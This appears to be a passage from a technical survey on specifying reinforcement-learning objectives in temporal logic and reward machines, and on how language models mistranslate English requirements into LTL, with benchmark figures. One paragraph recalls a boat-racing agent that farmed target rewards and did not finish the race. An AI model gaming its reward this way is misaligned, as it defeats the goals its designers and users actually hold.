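This section has so far covered which sets of traces a language can describe, but in reinforcement learning it also matters which behaviour an objective favours. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of stating an objective, by how they can rank policies. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and every objective ranks all the policies in an environment, possibly with ties. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

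They determine, for all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, whether the first can express everything the second can. They compare whole rankings of policies rather than only the top policy, because training often fails to reach the best policy, and the order of the others then affects what the agent learns.

LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings of policies that the other cannot. Under LTL, a policy's value is the probability that an endless run satisfies the formula. Under a reward machine, it is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. Both use the environment's transitions directly, so a poor labelling function does not affect the results.

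**A ranking that only LTL can produce.** In Subramani and colleagues' example, an agent starts in a state that it can leave but never return to, and the objective is never to leave. In the migration version, an agent looks after the only copy of a database forever, and at each step it either waits or deletes the copy. The formula is G ¬d, where d means that the agent deletes the copy. Let π_α be the policy that deletes with probability α at each step. π₀ satisfies the formula with probability 1. For any α above zero, the copy survives t steps with probability (1 − α)ᵗ, which approaches zero as t grows, so π_α satisfies the formula with probability 0. LTL therefore ranks π₀ first and ties all the others.

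No reward machine gives this ranking. Because of discounting, rewards after some step T hardly matter. If α is small enough, the agent will almost certainly delete nothing in the first T steps, so it earns almost as much as π₀. The value of π_α therefore approaches the value of π₀ as α approaches zero. If all the policies with α above zero have the same value V, then π₀ must also have value V, which ties it with them.

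For example, suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the copy intact. The value of π_α is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)). With γ = 0.99, the value is 100 for an agent that never deletes the copy and about 99 for one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting it at each step, although the second agent is certain to delete it eventually.

This machine still ranks π₀ first, so an agent trained to the optimum would never delete. The difference matters more when a risk also brings a benefit. In another example from Hahn and colleagues, a robot patrols four corner rooms, and a loose wire blocks the corridor between two of them. The robot can take the long way round or try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of breaking down for good. A reward for each completed round can favour the repair, because the shorter route makes up for the risk.

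Raising the discount factor may not help. If the corridors are equally long, a safe round takes six corridors and a round after the repair takes four. In the long run, the safe robot averages 1/6 ≈ 0.17 rounds per corridor and the risky one averages 0.8/4 = 0.2. A penalty for breaking down could reverse the preference, but the size needed depends on the risk and the distances.

Reward machines can rank some sets of policies that a temporal logic formula cannot. Subramani and colleagues consider an environment with a single state and three actions, each of which leads back to that state. They ask for a strict order among the three policies that always take the same action. The actions could be a good, an acceptable and a poor way of running a nightly backup. Each policy produces exactly one trace, on which a formula is either true or false, so at least two of the policies must tie. A reward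 machine with one state can order all three by giving rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which produce total values of 1/(1 − γ), 0 and −1/(1 − γ).

LTL can rank many policies when outcomes depend on chance, since a policy that succeeds in 90% of runs beats one that succeeds in 60%, but it cannot rank several different outcomes that are each certain.

Neither LTL nor reward machines can express some reasonable objectives. For example, an engineer may want a migration to succeed with at least a certain probability and not care about any improvement beyond that. LTL and reward machines both assign a number to each run and take the average, and Subramani and colleagues prove that no objective defined this way can express such a threshold. If good runs score higher than bad ones, making good runs more likely always raises the average, even past the threshold.

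The comparison is limited to policies that choose actions from the current state alone. Its results showing that one formalism cannot express another also hold for policies that use the history, but some of its results showing that one formalism can express another do not.

### Why other authors rank reward machines below LTL

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues that reward machines are less expressive than LTL and equivalent to regular expressions because they cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence. Shao compares sets of traces rather than rankings of policies, which explains the apparent contradiction with Subramani and colleagues.

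*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* defines four ways to build a set of infinite traces from a set Z of finite traces: include those with some prefix in Z, every prefix in Z, infinitely many prefixes in Z, or all but finitely many prefixes in Z. A machine that gives one reward when a task is complete handles "some prefix", and one that gives one penalty at the first violation handles "every prefix". But GF k, which requires the backup to be intact infinitely often, needs "infinitely many", and no finite part of a run can show whether it holds.

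LTL can therefore describe sets of endless traces that a regular expression cannot, but a regular expression can describe a check at every second step, which LTL cannot. So Shao's "less expressive" is inaccurate for the comparison with LTL, though accurate for the one with ω-automata, which read endless traces and accept or reject them by what recurs forever. On finite traces, reward machines are more expressive than LTLf. They can follow the automaton of any LTLf formula, given a signal for the last step, and can also check a condition at every second step, which LTLf cannot express.

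What a reward machine can express also depends on how its rewards are combined over a run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) replaces discounting with the limit average, which is the average reward per step as the run grows longer. In the example with the only copy, the agent that never deletes then has value 1 and every other π_α has value 0, as under LTL. The paper translates every objective that an ω-automaton can express into a reward machine with limit-average rewards, and any policy that is optimal for those rewards is also optimal for the objective. The weakness in the example therefore comes from discounting rather than from the machine's finite memory.

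The positive result on translating from LTL requires a reward machine that reads the environment's actual states and actions. The kind used for the migration reads only the letters from a labelling function, and an earlier result rules out such a translation for it.

### Objectives that an agent cannot reliably learn

An objective may be easy to state but impossible to learn with a guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a standard criterion called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For any environment, tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses must stay within a fixed polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

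They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula is true. The formula a ∧ X a is finitary, with H = 2. F n and G(o ∨ k) are not finitary when runs have no fixed length limit.

The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. Each action usually leaves it in g, but with a small probability p moves it to one of two states, a good state h or a bad state q, where it stays. In one environment the first action can lead to h and the second to q, and in the other the actions are swapped. The objective is F h. An agent that knew which environment it was in would succeed with probability 1 by repeating the action that can lead to h.

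With N samples, the chance of never seeing the agent leave g is at least (1 − p)^N. In that case the samples give no clue about which action is right, and the algorithm must fail at least half the time in one of the two environments. Its failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)^N, and the criterion requires this to be at most δ. Solving for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p = 0.000001. Since the agent does not know p, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. The objective G ¬q has the same problem. In experiments with existing algorithms, Yang and colleagues found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

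The theorem concerns guarantees across all environments, and an agent may still learn well in a particular one. It also places no limit on a program that checks a plan or blocks a command. Yang and colleagues list several ways to get a guarantee back, and each gives something up:

- **A fixed horizon.** If the job must finish within 200 steps, the first 200 steps decide every formula. A migration that finishes at step 201 then counts as a failure, and a backup lost at step 201 does not count at all.
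- **A known environment.** A lower bound on the transition probabilities rules out arbitrarily small values of p. Somebody has to know that bound, which is hard for rare failures.
- **A best-effort result.** The algorithm returns a policy along with whatever tolerance it can guarantee. The tolerance may be 1, which guarantees nothing.
- **Discounting.** Later events count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty for a deletion at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight it would have at the start.

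A follow-up, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), helps explain why discounting works. It proves that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that any two runs that agree for long enough have almost the same value. Discounted rewards have this property because late steps hardly affect the value. For the same reason, a reward machine cannot distinguish an agent that never deletes from one that very rarely does.

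Discounting can also be built into the logic, as in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), which turns formulas of a discounted version of LTL into finite reward machines. Other methods keep the original formula and approximate it by moving the discount factor towards 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) mentions one that provably converges in finite environments. But Yang and colleagues note that for some of these methods, the discount factor that gives the right policy depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

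### What richer languages cost

Each task above can be specified in a more expressive language, but the entailment test then often becomes harder or even undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly.

| Task | Possible extension | Effect on the entailment test |
|---|---|---|
| A check at every second step | Linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which adds regular expressions to LTLf | Still PSPACE-complete, as for LTLf |
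| One approval for each deletion | Automata with counters | Decidable for one counter that approvals raise and deletions lower; undecidable in general for two counters that the automaton can test for zero |
| Keeping a secret | HyperLTL | Decidable if the subgoals and the goal use only "for all traces"; undecidable in general |
| Rules about any name or amount | First-order temporal logic | Undecidable in general |
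| Degrees of success | Numerical rewards | No longer a yes-or-no question; somebody has to choose the numbers |

The reply is convincing for the first task, where the extra expressive power does not increase worst-case complexity. Adding counting or names mainly limits the checks possible before execution. A program that monitors a single run can still easily count approvals or keep a list of verified names, even when no algorithm can decide entailment for the full language.

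Secrecy is harder to monitor because one run is never enough to show a leak. The engineer has to run the agent again with different secret data and compare the runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even if nothing leaks, and the comparison then has to be statistical.

Subramani and colleagues find formalisms for specifying training objectives that can express everything LTL and reward machines can, but suspect that none of the most expressive ones is tractable to optimise in general. One of the more expressive formalisms combines many reward functions. To express everything it can, it needs one for every combination of state, action and next state, so an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 10 million reward functions.

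Hahn and colleagues propose a smaller step, a machine that carries both rewards and a condition on what must happen infinitely often. The agent first maximises the probability of meeting the condition and only then considers the rewards. The patrolling robot therefore avoids the wire, and the robot with the coffee can still prefer to fetch the mail first. Their learning algorithm converges, but Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies to the condition, so no fixed number of samples guarantees a good policy.

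### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The model's subgoals for the migration omitted G(o ∨ k), which LTLf can express, so most of the trouble did not come from the limits of the language.

The same is true of a well-known case that Hahn and colleagues discuss, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game earned reward for hitting targets. The designers assumed it would also try to finish the race, but finishing earned no reward, and the agent learned to do something else. LTL can state the missing requirement as F finish. Combining that requirement with a preference for higher scores does require a richer formalism, such as the one Hahn and colleagues propose.

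An engineer can tell the two problems apart by trying to write the missing requirement as a formula. If a formula can express it, the specification was incomplete, and adding the formula repairs it. If the attempt fails because a proposition is missing, as it would for "the backup contains the latest orders", the labelling function needs a new one. The engineer needs a different language only when no formula would work with any finite set of propositions, as with secrecy.

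## Errors in translating instructions into logic

Many engineers who can express a requirement in LTLf have a language model write the formula instead. The entailment test, monitor or reward machine then uses that formula without checking it against the English sentence.

### Lifting, translation and grounding

Suppose the engineer writes "Do not delete the old copy until you have verified the backup", meaning ¬d W v. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, distinguish three stages that turn such a sentence into a usable formula:

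1. **Lifting** replaces phrases with placeholders. The sentence becomes "Do not p₁ until p₂", where p₁ stands for "delete the old copy" and p₂ for "you have verified the backup".
2. **Translation** turns the lifted sentence into the formula ¬p₁ W p₂.
3. **Grounding** ties each placeholder to a condition in the actual system. Here p₁ becomes d and p₂ becomes v.

During lifting, a model might include the negation in the phrase, so that p₁ stands for "do not delete the old copy" and the lifted sentence is "p₁ until p₂". If the model then grounds p₁ as d, the closest match on the list, the result is d W v, which requires the agent to run a delete command at every step before the verification.

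A model might translate "until" as a sequence of events and write G(p₂ → F p₁), which says that a deletion eventually follows every verification. The trace {p₁}, {p₂}, {p₁} (delete, verify, delete) satisfies this formula even though the first deletion wrongly comes before the verification.

In grounding, where a model matches phrases in an instruction to logical propositions, it might match "verified the backup" to k, which means only that the backup is intact. The formula ¬d W k forbids the agent from deleting the old copy (d) until k is true. It therefore allows the run {b, o, k}, {d, k}, in which the backup is intact from the start and the agent deletes the old copy without ever checking the backup.

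All three wrong formulas are valid LTLf, so a syntax check accepts them.

### Scoring each stage separately

English and colleagues built the benchmark VLTL-Bench to measure each stage separately. They took 36 pairs of lifted sentences and formulas from an earlier translation system, nl2spec, and added seven of their own. A program fills these 43 templates with actions and objects from three scenarios: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. Each entry also has one trace that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it.

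| Stage | Model | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting (overlap with the correct phrases) | GPT-4.1-mini | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation of correctly lifted sentences | Fine-tuned t5-base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding (every placeholder in the sentence correct) | Best of three GPT models | 68.6% (GPT-4o-mini) | 51.4% (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 13.0% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
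| End to end | t5-base for translation, GPT models for the rest | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The 100% score is less impressive than it looks because lifted sentences follow only 43 patterns, but it does help to locate the errors. In a further experiment, English and colleagues grounded the formulas that t5-base had produced from correctly lifted sentences. All of these formulas were correct before grounding, but only 54.4%, 60.8% and 46.2% passed a test on the good and bad traces afterwards. Grounding must have caused the whole drop. The end-to-end scores are almost identical, so grounding probably accounts for most of that drop too.

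Grounding these sentences is hard partly because they don't use the system's own names. A warehouse sentence may mention a "long chair" when the system's name is "bench". One prompt gave the GPT models nine worked examples but no list of valid names, so they often had to guess. A second prompt included the full list, but GPT-4.1-mini still grounded only 13.0% of warehouse sentences completely. The names come from a standard set of 80 object classes that also contains "couch", which would be a reasonable guess for a long chair.

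46.2% of warehouse formulas pass end to end, even though at most 13.0% of the sentences have fully correct grounding. This is probably because the end-to-end score counts a formula as correct if it accepts the good trace and rejects the bad one, which a wrong formula can also do. For example, ¬d W k accepts the trace {b, o, k}, {v, o, k}, {d, k} and rejects the trace {d}, {v}, just as the correct formula does. A formula that accepted or rejected each trace at random with equal probability would pass a quarter of the time. The end-to-end scores therefore probably understate the loss from grounding.

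These GPT models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Types of error

Later studies classify errors by what is wrong with the formula. The table gives an example of each main type for the migration. The extra letter f means "the backup disk is more than 90% full".

| Error | Correct formula | Wrong formula | What the wrong formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | G((o ∨ k) ∧ (d → F n)) | G(o ∨ k) ∧ (d → F n) | Deleting at any step after the first without notifying the customer |
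| Wrong temporal operator | ¬d U v | ¬d W v | Finishing without a verification |
| Reversed implication | G(d → k) | G(k → d) | Deleting when there is no intact backup |
| Missing condition | (¬d W v) ∧ F n | ¬d W v | Never notifying the customer |
| Wrong proposition | ¬d W v | ¬d W k | Deleting as soon as a backup exists |
| Invented event | G(f → F n) | G(rise(f) → F n) | Notifying nobody if the disk is already too full at the start |

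Scope and operator errors are common when one temporal condition is nested inside another. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, on requirements from 13 fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They gave it a definition of every proposition. On new requirements, 93.7% of its outputs were well formed, but only 27.8% were logically equivalent to the reference formula.

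Quansah and Bonnah then examined 100 of the wrong formulas that were neither contradictory nor trivially true. They attributed 41% to wrong scope, 28% to confusion between "until" and similar operators, 17% to wrong, missing or invented propositions, and 9% to misreading the definitions. Flan-T5-XL is a small model from 2022, so its score of 27.8% is weak evidence of how current large models would perform. So are the test scores of GPT-4o (14.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (15.4%), which each had five examples in the prompt.

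The same kinds of error appear in a much stronger model. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 64.9% of the least nested LTL requirements wrong and 50.3% of those in each of two more deeply nested groups, so a requirement with little nesting is not necessarily easy to translate. In the least nested group, 52.9% of the errors were confused operators and 41.9% were errors of scope or nesting.

**Invented events.** Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, study signal temporal logic, which describes measured quantities such as current or altitude over intervals of time. They analysed 75 wrong formulas from GPT-5.4:

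- 40.0% contained a temporal operator that the requirement did not call for, such as "rise".
- 34.7% contained a mistake in a number or a unit conversion.
- 34.7% had an unclear or mismatched signal name.

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. One requirement begins "If the current surges past 75 amperes". The reference formula applies whenever the current is above 75, but GPT-5.4 wrote rise(current > 75), which is true only at the moment the current crosses the threshold.

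Real requirements rarely follow a template. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from seven real specification documents five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand.

| Model | Correct on the first try | At least one correct in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
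| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

Just two of the 15 requirements account for about two-fifths of the failures. One allows a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. Averaged over the six models, only 17% of first tries were correct, mostly because the models reversed the implication. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote

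G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that the automatic mode is active and p that the override is permitted. This says when the override must be permitted but never forbids it. If e is true, the "if" part is false and the formula requires nothing, so a run that permits the override during e still passes. The prohibition needs an implication such as G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)).

The other difficult requirement is that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% of first tries were correct. By contrast, all six models always succeeded on a longer requirement about retrying a failed connection, though the researchers had rated it as hard. That requirement states explicitly what triggers the retries and what ends them. Clear temporal wording seems to help models more than brevity does.

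### Results from late 2026

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of instructions. A translation counts as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos | 91.0% | 88.5% |
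| 1,992 sentences about five colours, many with nested conditions | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 reworded commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Both models received the allowed propositions, rules for writing formulas and worked examples. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-6 Astra was set to low reasoning effort. Because of typos and inconsistent names, the supplied list lacked a needed proposition for 1.8% of the sentences in the robot instructions, so a few of the errors there were hard to avoid.

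Grounding no longer seems to be a major obstacle when the vocabulary is short. For the rover, the models had to match reworded commands to 36 propositions and still got more than 96% right. Matching commands to a company's hundreds of similarly named storage volumes would be harder. Both models got about a quarter of the colour sentences wrong even with the vocabulary supplied, so nested conditions remain difficult.

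Scores have also risen for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a user describes a starting state and a goal, and a separate program called a planner finds the plan. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) found that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations followed the language's syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner can solve the wrong problem. For example, if the translated goal is only that the old copy is gone, the shortest plan is to delete it straight away.

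The best model in that study, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B, scored 34.2%. Many errors came from models declaring types for objects when the given definitions did not use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, so the low scores are partly due to formatting.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) found that six models translated more than 92% of video game testers' informal goals correctly, with Gemini 2.5 Flash doing best at 96%. Those goals differ from the problems in *Planetarium*, so the two studies do not measure progress on the same test. Even so, the 24.8–34.2% range is a poor guide to current models, although Dantas and colleagues cite it in their 2026 survey as evidence that specification is the bottleneck.

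### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 was right on 83% of first tries in Newcomb and Ochoa's study but on only 35–50% of the requirements in *SCP-NL2TL*. Scores depend heavily on how researchers judge a formula, where the sentences come from and whether the model receives the vocabulary.

The strictest way to score a translation is to compare its formula with the reference formula as strings of symbols. English and colleagues note that earlier translation systems often scored above 90% this way on existing datasets. But string matching rejects correct answers written in a different form. If the reference is ¬d W v, for example, it rejects the equivalent F d → (¬d U v).

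Ye and colleagues use a slightly more lenient method that compares the structure of the formulas and ignores the order of parts joined by "and" or "or". By this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 26% of their English requirements correctly. People judged a random sample of 100 by meaning, so they could accept "rotational_speed" where the reference formula had "rpm", and they marked 53% correct.

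The ranking also changed under human judgement. The researchers' own system, based on Qwen3-4B and trained on the benchmark's data, scored 51% by structure and 53% by human judgement. It led Claude Opus 4.7 by a wide margin under automatic matching but had no lead under human judgement. Much of its advantage seems to have come from learning the benchmark's names and conventions.

A test of logical equivalence checks whether two formulas entail each other. It accepts any correct rewriting but still counts a different name for a proposition as an error. The result also depends on whether the traces are finite or infinite. Quansah and Bonnah, and Schön and colleagues, both test equivalence on infinite traces, where GF k and FG k differ, although they mean the same on the finite trace of a migration.

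Tests that check a formula on sample traces are even easier to pass, as the end-to-end scores on VLTL-Bench show. Human judges can recognise several correct formulas for one sentence, but their verdicts are harder to reproduce.

Testing a fine-tuned model on template sentences can overstate its accuracy. Schön and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on synthetic rover commands and paraphrases. It translated 94.6% of new synthetic commands correctly, but only 83.6% of commands that a language model had reworded. New formula structures were even harder. The researchers' own small translator scored 44.1% on the colour sentences when trained only on the original training set, which lacked the formula structures in the test. Adding synthetic sentences with more varied structures raised the score to 66.3%, even though none had the same structure as a test formula.

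Test sets of real requirements avoid the problem of templates, but they tend to be small. In a set of 15, each requirement accounts for almost 7 percentage points of the score.

A language model has less to work out when it is given the propositions and their definitions. When Quansah and Bonnah withheld the definitions, the share of correct formulas fell from 27.8% to 19.3%.

Newcomb and Ochoa instead let each model invent its own propositions. This avoids a mismatch with a fixed list, but somebody still has to connect the invented propositions to the real system, and the 83% score does not cover that work. Some models put several conditions into one proposition, or defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions. A checker would treat those two as unrelated and could consider traces in which both are true.

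### When a sentence has several correct formulas

Some apparent errors are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. "Do not delete the old copy until you have verified the backup" has at least four defensible formulas:

| Formula | Reading | A trace on which it differs from ¬d W v |
|---|---|---|
| ¬d W v | No deletion comes before the first verification | – |
| ¬d U v | The agent must also verify the backup at some point | {b}, {b} |
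| ¬d W (v ∧ ¬d) | The verification must happen at an earlier step than the deletion | {b}, {v, d} |
| (¬d W v) ∧ G(b → (¬d W v)) | Each new backup needs its own verification before any further deletion | {b}, {v}, {b}, {d} |

The sentence does not make clear which of these the engineer wants. G(v → F d), however, is wrong because it allows a deletion before any verification, which every reasonable reading of the sentence forbids. An engineer can often tell ambiguity from mistranslation by finding a trace on which two formulas disagree and checking whether the sentence settles if that trace is allowed. If it does, one of the formulas is a mistranslation. Otherwise, the person who wrote the sentence has to choose between them.

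By this test, some of GPT-5.4's invented events are debatable. Ye and colleagues take "surges past 75 amperes" to mean any moment when the current is above 75, but it could also mean the moment of crossing. The sentence does not specify what should happen if the current starts above 75. The 40% figure may therefore include some defensible readings.

A reference formula can also be wrong. One requirement in Ye and colleagues' benchmark is that a robot's gripper must stay within 5 cm of a target. The reference formula allows a deviation of only 0.5 cm along each axis, so a correct translation would count as an error. The researchers removed known problems with reference formulas before counting the 75 errors.

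Ambiguity cannot explain most of the failures, though. The human judges in that study could accept alternative wordings and equivalent formulas, but still rejected 47% of Claude Opus 4.7's English translations. Ye and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks include several reference formulas for each sentence.

An engineer who cannot ask the author which reading was intended can sometimes require all of them. The planned migration satisfies all four formulas in the table, so requiring them all would not block it. But doing so would reject a script that verifies and deletes in a single step, even if the author would have allowed it.

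## Finding translation errors before the formula is trusted

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls a translation a "silent failure" when it is a valid formula with the wrong meaning. An engineer can look for these errors by reviewing the translation piece by piece, running automatic checks on the formula, using a translator that declines when it is uncertain, or asking someone which example runs are acceptable. Each method compares the formula with something else, such as a person's judgement or a second translation, and misses any error the two share.

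### Reviewing the translation in parts

The tool nl2spec, which Cosler and colleagues released in 2023, takes an English requirement and returns a formula with a list of sub-translations. Each pairs a phrase with a piece of formula, such as "you have verified the backup" with v. The user can correct, add or delete pairs, and the language model then rewrites the whole formula. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces nl2spec's results on 36 difficult requirements. Users' corrections raised the number of correct formulas from 16 to 31 with OpenAI's Codex model, and from 12 to 21 with GPT-3.5.

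The model still assembles the final formula, so it can get the scope wrong even when every pair is right. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) built SynthTL, which uses an ordinary program to assemble the formula instead. The model replaces phrases in the requirement with symbols and writes a short formula over those symbols. It then does the same for each phrase until none can be split further.

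For the migration, the top of the tree would read "Do not A until B", with the formula ¬A W B. Its two branches would pair "delete the old copy" with d and "you have verified the backup" with v. A reviewer checks each short formula against its phrase, and the program substitutes d for A and v for B. If the model had chosen k for the second branch, the reviewer would see "you have verified the backup" next to "the backup is intact", which is easier to notice than one wrong letter in a long formula.

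Mendoza and colleagues tested SynthTL on the English specifications, each 268 to 643 words long, of three modules of a protocol that parts of a chip use to exchange data. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, SynthTL reached a correct formula in all six trials. nl2spec failed in all six, although it received correct sub-translations in every round. SynthTL's reviewer inspected between 81 and 117 items per trial, but the formulas were on average 2.43% as long as the full specification. The reviewer also had to supply the formula for more than a third of the tree's nodes. The results measure how much work a review takes but not how often people make mistakes, because the reviewer in this test always recognised a correct formula.

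Evidence from aerospace also suggests that models struggle mainly with combining propositions into a formula. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions in 112 requirements but wrote correct formulas for only 49 of the requirements. Their tool, Req2LTL, has the model fill in a tree that engineers can view as a diagram, then uses fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. Its formulas were correct 88.4% of the time.

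An example from Ma and colleagues shows that reviewers can disagree about which formula is correct. The requirement says that while two navigation modules are active, the system uses a weighted average of their angles unless it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses "until", so it also requires one of those two events to happen eventually. GPT-4o's formula requires the average whenever both modules are active and neither exception applies. Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as wrong, but it seems a reasonable reading of "unless".

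SynthTL adds a check against the chip's design. If the reviewer accepts several readings of an ambiguous phrase, a model checker searches for a combination of readings that the design satisfies. This can hide a fault, because the search may pick a reading under which a faulty design passes. SynthTL reduces the risk by returning the strictest of the readings that hold. An engineer planning a migration has no finished design to check against, so they must choose between the readings themselves.

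### Checking syntax, consistency and fixed safety rules

Andresel and colleagues' tool, LTLGuard, translates a set of English requirements into formulas that parse and do not contradict each other. It works with small models that a company can run on its own computers. The tool adds similar solved examples to the prompt and blocks any next word that would break LTL's grammar. A parser then reports remaining errors to the model. Finally, a solver checks whether the formulas are consistent. If they are not, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a smaller group of the formulas that conflict on their own.

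Valid syntax was much easier to achieve than correct meaning. With Mistral-7B, the full system raised the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share of correct ones only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

The consistency check can expose a mistranslation by accident. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. The model translated the second as G ¬request ("there is never a request"). The solver found that this conflicted with the third requirement, F request, which revealed the error. Without the third requirement, it would have found no conflict, because a run with no requests satisfies the other two formulas. For two other wordings of the second requirement, one version of the tool joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removed the contradiction.

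A consistency check cannot detect a formula whose only fault is being too weak, because any trace that satisfies a set of formulas still satisfies the set after one of them is weakened. The check therefore still passes if the engineer leaves out F n or writes ¬d W v instead of the intended ¬d U v.

A fixed safety rule gives the checker a more reliable standard for comparison. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, which takes a driving instruction, a description of the surroundings and a safety rule in LTL. GPT-4 writes a formula, and a program tests whether the formula entails the rule. If it doesn't, GPT-4 explains the counterexample in one call and revises the formula in another. Only one of 50 first translations passed the test. After revision, AutoSafeLTL returned formulas for 36 of the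 50 instructions, and all 36 entailed the rule. It returned no formula for the other 14 within 25 rounds, partly because the checking tools crashed and partly because some instructions had no compliant translation.

Li and colleagues judged that 88% of the returned formulas matched the instructions. Their worked example shows how a repair can lose the meaning. The first translation required the car to go straight for 200 metres at some point, which is F s. The repaired formula contains

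G(start → (F s ∨ G ¬s))

Every trace satisfies this, because from any step onwards s either happens or never happens. The instruction to drive 200 metres has disappeared, although the formula passes the safety check.

For the migration, an engineer could get the same guarantee by joining G(o ∨ k) to the translated formula with "and", since the combined formula always entails G(o ∨ k). A consistency check would then show whether any run can satisfy both parts. Neither step shows whether the rest of the formula has the same meaning as the sentence it translates.

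### Translators that ask for help or abstain

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how much uncertainty a system should tolerate. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a translator that builds a formula one symbol at a time. The user sets a target, such as 95% correct formulas. The translator returns a formula, asks the user to choose between a few symbols, or stops.

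At each step, the system asks GPT-4o for the next symbol ten times and records the share of valid answers that each option receives. To decide which options to keep, it first runs on 200 instructions whose correct formulas are known. For each instruction, it takes the lowest share that the correct symbol received at any step and subtracts it from 1. For a 95% target, the cut-off q is the 191st smallest of the 200 results. On a new instruction, the system keeps every option whose share is at least 1 − q.

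Suppose q is 0.7, so an option needs 30% of the answers to stay. If GPT-4o has to choose the proposition for "verified the backup" and answers v six times and k four times, both stay. The system then asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, the same question and keeps only the options that pass the cut-off for both models. If more than one is left, the user chooses.

The formula for a new instruction is guaranteed to be correct with probability at least 95%, provided that the new instruction and the 200 examples are independent draws from the same distribution and that the user picks the right symbol whenever it is on the list. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on robot deliveries like those in the examples, and then on unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages and answering questions.

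| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Formulas needing the user, familiar tasks | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing the user, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

The small shortfalls on familiar tasks could be due to chance. On unfamiliar tasks, the guarantee no longer applies, and the system gives little warning. At the 99% target, it got 15.5% of formulas wrong but asked for help with only 6%. A company that calibrates such a translator on robot commands and then uses it for database jobs should expect similar results.

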